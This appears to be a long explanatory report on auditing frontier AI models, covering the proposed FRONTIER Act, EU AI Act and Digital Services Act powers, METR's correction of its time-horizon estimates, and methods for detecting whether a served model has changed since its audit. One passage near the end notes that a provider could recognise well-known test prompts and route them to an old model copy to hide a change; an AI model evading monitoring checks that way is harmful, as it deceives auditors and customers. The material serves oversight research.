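### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

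Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are the lead sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees the same day. As of 9 September, it had made no further progress, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's plan for third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

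The bill would require an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer could no longer pass just by complying with a weak framework, but the verifier would have to make an extremely difficult judgment. Two competent verifiers could agree that the Polish filter fails 40% of the time and still disagree about whether a popular chatbot's benefits outweigh the added risk of a chemical attack.

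The bill sets a timetable for responding to the verifier's findings:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate.
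4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer publishes it with redactions and sends the department a separate account that includes the verifier's opinion.

Because the department receives the report at the same time as the developer, the developer cannot block an unfavourable report or quietly withdraw after reading it. Officials can also obtain the unredacted report and review redactions that seem too broad. The public has fewer rights, since the developer must publish the original report but not the verifier's later opinion on the developer's response.

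The developer would have to answer the recommendations, but the bill does not plainly require it to carry them out. The penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to failures such as refusing access, not responding or misrepresenting the response. The department would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could add such a requirement. Without one, a developer could reply that it had no plans to improve the Polish filter, and the verifier could do little more than call that inadequate.

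The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it, but the Secretary would decide whether to act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. A filter that fails in Polish may be a serious weakness without posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill offers few ways to force a repair. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this system of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without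 records made at the time and truly independent verification.

If a verified model turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the department would have to revoke the verifier's license, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, which could offset their wish to please the developers who pay them. It could also encourage verifiers to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make it harder for developers to see which ones matter.

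The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This fits the economic model described earlier, which favoured penalising the company rather than its certifier. But the immunity also covers careless work, so licence revocation would be the main deterrent to carelessness.

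If the bill passes before 2028, the first Illinois audit may never take place. The bill would prevent states from imposing their own requirements on audits of catastrophic AI risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. The largest developers would face a stronger federal regime, but a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years could face no audit requirement.

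### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies mainly on a regulator that can investigate for itself. Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models). It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

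Article 93 lets the Commission turn its conclusions into obligations by requesting that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An auditor's result in Polish would not meet this test by itself, but it could give the Commission a reason to evaluate the model. A private report that found no problems would not stop the Commission from doing its own evaluation.

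The Act as adopted allows fines on these companies from 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, they can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, which is 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. The grounds include ignoring a request under Article 93, refusing access for an evaluation, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or negligently. "Incomplete" covers a truthful answer that leaves out something the Commission requested. This ground applies to answers given to the Commission, so a developer that gives a private evaluator an incomplete answer does not break the rule unless it repeats the answer to the Commission.

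Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to adopt a decision that makes them binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. For example, the chatbot's developer might offer to test its filter in all 24 official EU languages before each release. Such a decision would make that testing a legal obligation.

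The Commission gets a remedy without winning a long dispute, and the company avoids a formal order that might be harsher. But the company knows more about the problem than the Commission does when it makes its offer. If its engineers know that the filter fails whenever an attacker mixes two languages, a promise to test 24 languages one at a time would sound generous and leave that weakness in place. The Commission would have declared the matter closed based on that remedy, so the grounds for reopening the decision are important. Article 101 does not specifically list a broken commitment as a reason for a fine. The Commission would probably have to treat the breach as a failure to comply with a measure under Article 93, or as a violation of the underlying duty.

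Private evaluators enter the EU system through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, companies may often rely on this exception.

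The Code does include a stopping rule, under which signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. An adverse outside finding is evidence that bears on that judgement, but the company makes the judgement itself, using criteria it has set in advance. This resembles OpenAI's framework, except that the Commission can examine the company's reasoning and start an investigation if it disagrees.

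### A duty to answer the auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives private findings a more direct effect. Under Article 37, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

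The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe the alternative measures it has taken to deal with any violation. It must later publish both the audit report and its response, apart from certain confidential information. If a rule like this applied to the chatbot, the developer would have to respond to the finding. It could argue that the auditor's Polish attacks were unrealistic, or it could block the dangerous topics in Polish until it had a better filter.

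The table compares the five instruments. The row for the FRONTIER Act covers only its largest developers.

| Instrument | Who must commission the audit | Access owed | Response to an adverse finding | Highest penalty for false or incomplete disclosure | Is the regulator free to disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signatory companies, voluntarily | Not specified | The company sees that problems are "remediated" | None | Yes; the Accord gives regulators no role |
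| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | All reasonably necessary materials | Publication, but no reply | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Materials, records, staff and systems, on request | Written reply within 14 days | $1 million a day | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models itself | Documents, the model and source code, on request | Compliance with the Commission's request | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission makes the finding |
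| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Data, premises and answers to questions | Adopt the recommendations or justify not doing so, within a month | 6% of turnover | Yes |

The duty to answer suits uncertain findings because it applies whether or not the auditor is right. A developer with a good objection can state it publicly, and the regulator can compare the two arguments. A bad objection becomes evidence in any later case. The duty still works only if the auditor finds the problem and the regulator reads the reply.

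### Box-ticking and legal shields

The Gujarat experiment suggests that findings change behaviour only if they have consequences. But consequences also give a developer more to lose from an honest audit, so it may disclose less, choose an easier auditor or fight harder over the wording of the findings.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects could combine. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw. If auditors under a voluntary regime detect half of these flaws and developers repair half of those they are told about, 150 remain. Under a mandatory regime, developers must repair every flaw that auditors find. If they also disclose less and detection falls to 30%, auditors find 60 flaws and 140 remain after repairs.

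The mandatory regime leaves slightly fewer flaws overall, but its clean reports are less reliable: 140 of 940 miss a flaw (14.9%), compared with 100 of 900 (11.1%) under the voluntary regime. If detection fell below 25%, the mandatory regime would also leave more flaws. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much legal consequences would reduce disclosure by AI developers. But the example shows why a duty to repair needs a serious penalty for withholding information.

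Legal consequences can also encourage box-ticking. Lawyers can defend a decision more easily when it rests on a document than on an auditor's judgement, so a mandatory audit may drift towards checking that the right documents exist. The Illinois audit is particularly vulnerable because it compares the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist yet for frontier AI. A developer's filter could fail in Polish even if the developer had a complete risk register, a trained response team and a signed policy on multilingual testing.

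Compliance checks are still useful because they can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders often cannot tell, and two auditors are likely to agree on the answer. But an auditor who issues a favourable report should state clearly in it that they checked compliance and did not judge whether the model was safe. Otherwise readers may confuse the two and take more reassurance from the report than the auditor intended.

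A favourable audit could also protect a developer in court. As introduced in 2025, before legislators amended it, California's SB 813 would have had private organisations certify AI systems, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The Illinois law contains no such protection. It does not let victims sue for violations of the law itself, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. If they sue under those laws, a developer could still cite its audit as evidence that it took reasonable care.

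There is a case for some legal protection, because developers might accept deeper audits if a good result lowered their legal risk, and a company that followed expert advice has a better claim to have been careful than one that never sought any. But the protection would apply mostly when the audit had failed. If developers repair every flaw their auditors find, any later harm from a flaw that existed at the time of the audit must come from one the auditor missed, and the victims would be suing a developer with a clean report. A developer that hid its worst evidence would also be more likely to get a clean report, and so the protection.

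A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting only developers that had disclosed everything material, and by letting a victim challenge the disclosure in court. In the filter example, the developer would lose its protection if its engineers knew they had trained the filter only on English text and the auditor never saw their note. The developer would then have a reason to hand over the note without being asked.

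## Challenging and correcting a finding that understated the risk

Suppose that in the filter example the developer never hands over the engineers' note, and the auditor tests only in English in March. In September, an independent researcher gets 40 of 100 Polish-language attacks past the filter. Anyone who wants to correct the March finding as an understatement has to first show that the weakness already existed in March.

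### Who can challenge a finding

Five parties could challenge the March report, and each holds different evidence.

| Who | Useful evidence | What they lack | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | History of changes to the filter; engineers' notes; internal tests | Very little | The finding is in its favour |
| Auditor | Its own prompts, logs and working notes | The March version of the filter, once its access has ended | Confidentiality terms; embarrassment |
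| Staff | Knowledge that the filter was trained only on English | Permission to discuss it | Fear of dismissal |
| Regulator | Whatever it has the power to demand | A reason to start looking | Limited staff and legal powers |
| Public | Tests of the product as it is now | The March version and all internal records | No right to an answer |

The researcher has the most reason to raise the question but can show only that the filter fails in September. The developer could settle it in an afternoon by checking the history of changes, but has the least reason to raise it. A complaint to a regulator could get the question answered if the regulator has the power to demand that history.

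Redaction further weakens an outsider's position. A reader of the March report can fairly criticise the method because the auditor tested only one language, but this does not show that the conclusion was wrong, since the filter might have worked well in Polish. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation had the same problem. They could criticise its narrow scope and its reliance on AI readers, but without transcripts they could not show that the investigators had misdescribed the agents' behaviour.

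Outsiders can examine a finding more closely when the evaluator publishes its data. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizons, which estimate the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, used METR's published task details to object that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. Another outsider re-analysed the results in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with the re-analysis's method for calculating one of the main figures. But about 85% of the tasks are private, so outsiders can redo METR's calculations but can't check most of the tasks for faults.

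### METR's correction of its time horizons

METR found a mistake in these estimates in early 2026. It had added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February with a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported. METR therefore expected the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected its statistical model, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

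METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains what went wrong. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls as the length of the task, t, increases:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks. Until 3 March, the calculation also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

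The penalty made the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. Opus 4.6 succeeds at most of METR's tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, so few results constrain the far end of its curve. The penalty made the curve shallower, so it took longer to fall to 50% but dropped below 80% sooner. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, for example, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes with β = 0.6 and 45 minutes with β = 0.5.

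The mistake therefore overstated by up to 20% what recent models could do with a 50% success rate, and generally understated what models could do reliably. As a result, the old figures slightly exaggerated the risk from an attacker who can retry after a failure, but understated the risk from one who needs a model to complete tasks reliably.

The correction was smaller than some of the remaining uncertainties. METR calculates that leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in estimated task lengths might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure about this. METR reported these results as uncertainty and did not revise the headline figure again.

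That is a sensible way to treat reasonable disagreements, but METR itself has to decide what counts as a mistake and what counts as a reasonable choice. In one experiment, it treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which a critic could fairly call a flaw in the method. METR also found that a version of its statistical model with the same β for every AI system predicted unseen results better than the version it uses.

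The estimate also depends on Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of METR's public tasks. The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes came almost entirely from the model's high scores on a few public research tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them. If Anthropic's statement turned out to be wrong, METR might have to revise the figure again, but Anthropic holds the training data that would reveal the error.

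METR could fix its own mistake quickly because it already had the code and the results. It recorded the correction in the public log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the same day and published the full explanation 17 days later. The auditor in the filter example would need the developer's records to find the error and possibly the developer's permission to publish the correction. Even then, someone who had already copied the old figure into a forecast and never returned to the page would miss a correction in the log.

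### What financial auditors have to do

Financial auditors have a written procedure for facts that existed when they signed a report but emerged later. The American version is the PCAOB's *AS 2905*. The international standard, ISA 560, is similar, and Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, updated its edition, *ISA (UK) 560*, in 2025. Under these standards, once the accounts and the report are out, an auditor has no duty to look for problems until new information comes to the auditor's attention.

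Under AS 2905, the auditor first establishes whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report. It discusses the matter with the client and asks for the client's help with any investigation. It must then act if the facts would have affected its report and people who would care about them are relying, or are likely to rely, on the accounts.

Some errors fail this test. If GPT-5's true time horizon had been 20% longer than METR reported, at about 2 hours 44 minutes, METR's reassuring conclusion about the model would presumably still have held.

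If the error does matter, the auditor advises the client to tell the people relying on the report. The client can usually issue revised accounts with a new audit report, or include the correction in the next accounts if they are due very soon. If the investigation will take a long time, the client should immediately warn people not to rely on the old accounts. An AI developer could give the same kind of warning while an auditor is still working out how badly a filter failed.

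If the client refuses, the auditor notifies every member of the board. It then tells the client to stop associating the audit report with the accounts, and warns regulators and everyone it knows is relying on the report. British auditors have less certain means of giving such warnings, because under ISA (UK) 560 their action depends on their legal rights. They may speak at a company's annual general meeting but have no statutory right to write to its shareholders directly.

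| Step | In the filter example | Equivalent duty in AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the new information | Repeat the researcher's attacks on the March version of the filter | No general duty, and the auditor may no longer have access |
| Investigate with the client | Ask for the history of changes and the engineers' notes | No general duty on the developer to help after the audit |
| Have the client tell users | The developer warns customers that the March result does not cover Polish | No general duty |
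| Revise the report | The auditor adds the Polish result and explains the change | Voluntary, as in METR's promise to update its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report |
| Warn others if the client refuses | The auditor tells the board, regulators and known customers | No general duty, and the contract may forbid it |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Under a contract like OpenAI's, a correction would need the developer's approval, just as the original report did. The developer could approve a reassuring report in March and refuse to approve its correction in October, and the original would stay online.

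AS 2905 suggests a remedy that would not expose trade secrets. If the client won't cooperate, the auditor can say, without giving details, that it has received information the client has not helped to check, and that nobody should rely on the report if the information is true. An AI audit contract could let the auditor publish such a notice without the developer's approval. The PCAOB's interpretation *AI 22* covers new information that arrives after an auditor has resigned or been discharged. Most AI audits would need a similar provision, because the auditor's engagement often ends when the report comes out.

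Sometimes the auditor's own work is at fault. PCAOB's *AS 2901*, a new American standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires an auditor whose evidence did not support its opinion to obtain the missing evidence or take steps to stop people relying on the report. Under a similar rule, an auditor whose March report claimed that the filter worked in every language would have to test other languages, even if nobody had yet found a weakness. The rule would not apply if the report claimed only that the filter worked in English.

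Accountants have had weaker duties when they report on something other than financial statements, as AI auditors do. Under *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, which the PCAOB replaced at the end of 2016, these accountants "may wish to consider" the procedure for facts discovered after the report. An AI auditing standard with this wording would leave whether to follow that procedure up to an auditor who may want the developer's next contract.

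### Facebook's 2017 privacy assessment

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to hire an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

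Facebook had known since December 2015 about a case that cast doubt on this. That month, the Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users from an academic, who had collected it through a personality quiz. Facebook demanded that the consultancy and the academic delete the data, but it did not notify the affected users until 2018, after the story had become a scandal. It then said that as many as 87 million users might have been affected.

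PwC could have learned of the affair from newspaper coverage, so Facebook had not kept all of it secret from its assessor. But Facebook was much better placed to know how many people were affected and whether other apps had done the same thing. The public copy of PwC's assessment is redacted, and outsiders can't tell from it how much Facebook told PwC.

In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. It alleged, among other things, that the company had broken the 2012 order and had failed to police app developers properly. The settlement also required future assessors to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and barred them from relying primarily on statements by management. The FTC would approve the assessor and could remove it, and the settlement prohibited Facebook from misleading the assessor.

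Facebook did not admit the allegations, so the settlement never established whether PwC's conclusion had been wrong. The settlement also released the company from any claim that it had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019. The FTC therefore could not penalise Facebook under that order if it later found evidence of another breach from those years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because of this release.

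In May 2023, the FTC proposed tightening the order again, after the assessor working under the new rules had reported several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC wanted to stop the company, by then called Meta, from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta contested the proposal. The stricter rules may have helped the assessor find more problems, but the assessor and the programme had also changed since 2017, so comparing the two assessments is only weak evidence that the rules helped.

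Facebook's penalty came more than three and a half years after the company discovered the Cambridge Analytica problem. A correction that slow would be of little use to people relying on an AI audit, because the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

### Reopening a settled case in the EU

EU law specifies in advance when regulators can reopen some settled cases. In competition law, a company under investigation can offer commitments, which the European Commission makes binding. The Commission then closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. Under Article 9(2) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), it can reopen the case on three grounds:

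- There has been a material change in the facts on which it based its decision.
- The company has acted contrary to its commitments.
- The decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the parties.

Article 71(2) of the Digital Services Act has almost the same list for very large online platforms.

These grounds may not cover a remedy that both sides wrongly believed would work. For example, the developer might keep its earlier promise to test the filter in 24 languages one at a time, with nobody at the company knowing that the filter fails when an attacker mixes two. The promise would be kept and the facts would not have changed. The Commission could argue that the developer's information was incomplete, but the developer would reply that it had provided everything it knew. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", avoids this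 dispute by adding a fourth ground, that the commitments are not effective (Prighter, a compliance firm, reproduces the text).

The AI Act now has two counterparts to these rules. Article 75b, which the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament added in July 2026, covers certain AI systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The other, which covers general-purpose models, is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the final version of the evaluation rules that were still a draft earlier in the year.

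| Reason to reopen | Competition law and Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, certain systems | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | A significant change in systemic risk |
| Broken commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ineffective remedy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
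| Other reasons | No | No | No | Possible, because the list is open |

The rule for general-purpose models is the broadest. It also does not specify who must have supplied the incorrect information, whereas Article 75b refers to information from the company concerned. If an auditor sent the Commission the mistaken March report and the Commission relied on it to close a case, that could be enough to reopen the case, even if the developer had said nothing false.

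It is not entirely clear how this rule works with Article 93(3) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission make a developer's commitments binding. The rule expressly allows the Commission to reopen proceedings that could lead to a fine, and lists broken commitments as a reason, but it does not expressly allow the Commission to reopen the commitment decision itself. The Commission must also normally impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the end of continuing conduct, though steps in its investigation can restart that period, up to a maximum of about ten years.

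Outsiders have few rights in this process. A business that builds on the model and complained to the Commission can give its views before the case closes, but the independent researcher has no such right. The developer can see the Commission's evidence against it. A small group of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the evidence without redactions, but they are not allowed to share the redacted parts with the developer.

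AI audits could use the same arrangement in the other direction. If a serious critic disputed a redacted finding, two or three independent experts could read the full evidence under confidentiality terms and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. The critic would still have to trust the experts, but that is easier than trusting the developer that made the redactions.

### Finality and correction

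Developers have good reason to want findings to be final. A company that has repaired every flaw its auditor found needs to know it can release its product, and customers and insurers need a result that lasts long enough to act on. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* criticized an earlier draft of the Commission's rules for giving companies "ongoing uncertainty rather than a clean bill of health". If findings stayed open to challenge, competitors might also file weak challenges to cause trouble, and the few qualified auditors could spend their time re-examining old reports.

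Easy reopening could also discourage disclosure. Suppose the developer's engineers discover the weakness in Polish after the March audit. If the developer reports it, the auditor reopens the finding, which costs the developer $1 million in delays and repairs. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that somebody else finds the weakness and the developer has to pay the same $1 million plus a penalty for hiding it. A developer that cares only about money will report the weakness if $1 million is less than 20% of that combined sum, so the penalty has to exceed $4 million. That is more than the highest penalty for a single violation under the Illinois law.

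The required penalty would fall to just over $1.5 million if prompt reporting halved the cost of reopening. It would fall to just over $1 million, even without that discount, if outsiders had a 50% chance of finding the weakness. Better access for outside researchers would raise that chance and so make developers more willing to report problems themselves.

How much a developer discloses during the audit depends partly on what allows a finding to be reopened. A developer has a reason to hand over less if anything it discloses can later count against it. But if a finding can be reopened only when the developer withheld something, the developer has a reason to hand over more, because each document it discloses removes a possible ground for reopening. That rule would also need a safeguard against overwhelming the auditor with documents, like the one in Britain's Insurance Act.

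Some of the conflict disappears if correcting the report and penalising the developer are separate decisions. Suppose the developer gave the auditor the engineers' note in March and the auditor overlooked it. The finding still understated the risk and needs correcting, but there is little reason to punish an honest developer for the auditor's mistake. If the developer hid the note, a regulator could correct the record, impose a penalty and re-examine other findings that relied on the developer's word.

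Each response could then have its own standard of proof. A credible sign of error would be enough for the auditor to start checking, while a penalty would require proof that the developer had withheld or misrepresented something. A public warning would need a standard between the two, because it can damage a company whose filter turns out to have worked. Under AS 2905, an auditor whose client refuses to cooperate may issue such a warning only if the auditor believes the accounts are likely to be misleading and nobody should rely on the audit report. For the chatbot, 40 successful attacks in Polish and the developer's refusal to share the history of changes would probably meet that standard, but a single screenshot from an anonymous account would not.

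## When the system or its safeguards change after the audit

In the other version of the filter example, the developer replaced an effective filter with a cheaper, less effective one in June. A customer who signed a contract in July because of the March report was relying on a filter that the developer had already removed.

### What makes a sound finding stale

| Change | How it could undermine the finding |
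|---|---|
| Further training | Training that makes the chatbot more helpful also makes it refuse fewer dangerous requests |
| New tools | The chatbot can now run code, so it can carry out a cyberattack that it could previously only describe |
| More computation per task | The developer lets the model reason for longer, and it solves problems that it failed in the audit |
| Altered safeguards | The developer installs the cheaper filter |
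| Wider internal use | The auditor tested the model as a chatbot, but staff now let it write and run the company's own software |
| Better ways to draw out abilities | Someone invents a prompting method that gets answers the auditor could not get |

The developer usually learns of these changes first because it makes most of them. It schedules the training, builds the tools and sets the computing limits. It also tests new versions before release and logs how customers and staff use them. Customers may not know that a product has changed if its name stays the same.

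Sometimes even the developer doesn't know that its system has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A promise to report known changes would not have helped customers during those weeks.

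Outsiders may be the first to discover a better way to draw out a model's abilities. If attackers could already have used the method in March, the March finding understated the risk. If somebody invented it in July, the finding was right in March and the risk rose later, even though the developer changed nothing.

### Tying a finding to a particular system

To tell whether a system has changed, people need to know exactly what the auditor tested. Four methods can help.

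| Method | What it needs | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version record | The developer's list of the model version, filters, instructions and settings | Which system the developer says the auditor tested | Errors and unrecorded changes |
| Cryptographic hash | The file that contains the weights | Whether two files are identical | Anything outside the file |
| Statistical test | Answers from the audited version and the current one | Whether the answers differ by more than chance | Small changes, and changes that affect only untested prompts |
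| Hardware-attested audit | The weights, test code and test data, loaded into a secure enclave | A signed record that this model got this result | Anything outside the enclave, and flaws in the test itself |

Version records are the cheapest method, but they rely on the developer to report changes accurately. Companies often offer a fixed version of a model through their API, and customers assume that it will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that customers have no practical way to check this.

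A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, so if hashes taken in March and September match, the weights are almost certainly identical. But somebody has to calculate the September hash from the file actually used to serve customers, because a developer that just emails the auditor a code could send the old one. A mismatch also doesn't show how much a change matters, because a harmless change to the file alters the hash as completely as months of retraining.

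A model's safeguards and use can change while its weights stay the same. The developer could install the cheaper filter without touching the model, and the hashes would still match. It could also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In three incidents in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. An auditor can record hashes of the filter and the system prompt too, but hashes don't show who is using a model or for what.

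### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders who can't see the weights can compare a model's answers over time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take answers to the same prompts from a reference version and from the API under test. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matches, then calculate:

distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

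If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance between the sets should be close to zero. A distance larger than chance would explain is evidence that the sets came from different models.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked (altered so that others can recognise their text). It detected a mild form of compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, much less often.

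Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Every endpoint run by Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

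Anyone can download Llama to get reference answers, but with a closed model the auditor has to collect them during the audit, and should include answers to the attacks that matter to its finding. The result covers only the prompts in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass does not certify that a provider is serving the real model.

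A detected difference may also be unimportant. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

Newer tests are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" several times, record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and compare the averages with earlier ones. On 290 altered versions of five small models, many with only slight changes, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

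The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months. Those run by the provider Fireworks showed likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.8 for those run by Chutes. The test can't show whether a change came from new training, a new system prompt or new hardware. It also needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

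The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues, called B3IT, needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied:

1. The tester sends many random prompts three times each, with the model's randomness setting at its lowest.
2. Most prompts get the same first token every time. The tester keeps those that don't, since the model is probably close to a tie on them.
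3. The tester samples these prompts many times to record how often each token appears.
4. Later, the tester samples them again. Even a tiny change to the model can break a tie, so that one token starts to win every time.

For most of the commercial APIs they tried, the researchers found suitable prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT was about as accurate as the methods that use probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best test that needs only answers.

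Sensitive tests can raise too many alarms. If an auditor runs a test every hour and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an unchanged model will trigger about 438 false alarms a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or a second test to confirm each alarm.

These tests could also miss the cheaper filter completely, because the letter "x" and random text would presumably pass through either filter to the same model. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise a well-known test prompt and send it to an old copy of the model. The auditor would do better to rerun some of its own secret attacks alongside the general tests.

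### Signing the result in hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a stronger link between a result and a model, using the secure enclaves described earlier:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and data. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
2. The enclave runs the test. Its hardware signs a record that contains the result and the hashes of the model, code and data.
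3. The enclave publishes the record in a public log.
4. When a customer sends a prompt, an enclave checks that the model's hash matches the log, and signs the answer as coming from the audited model.

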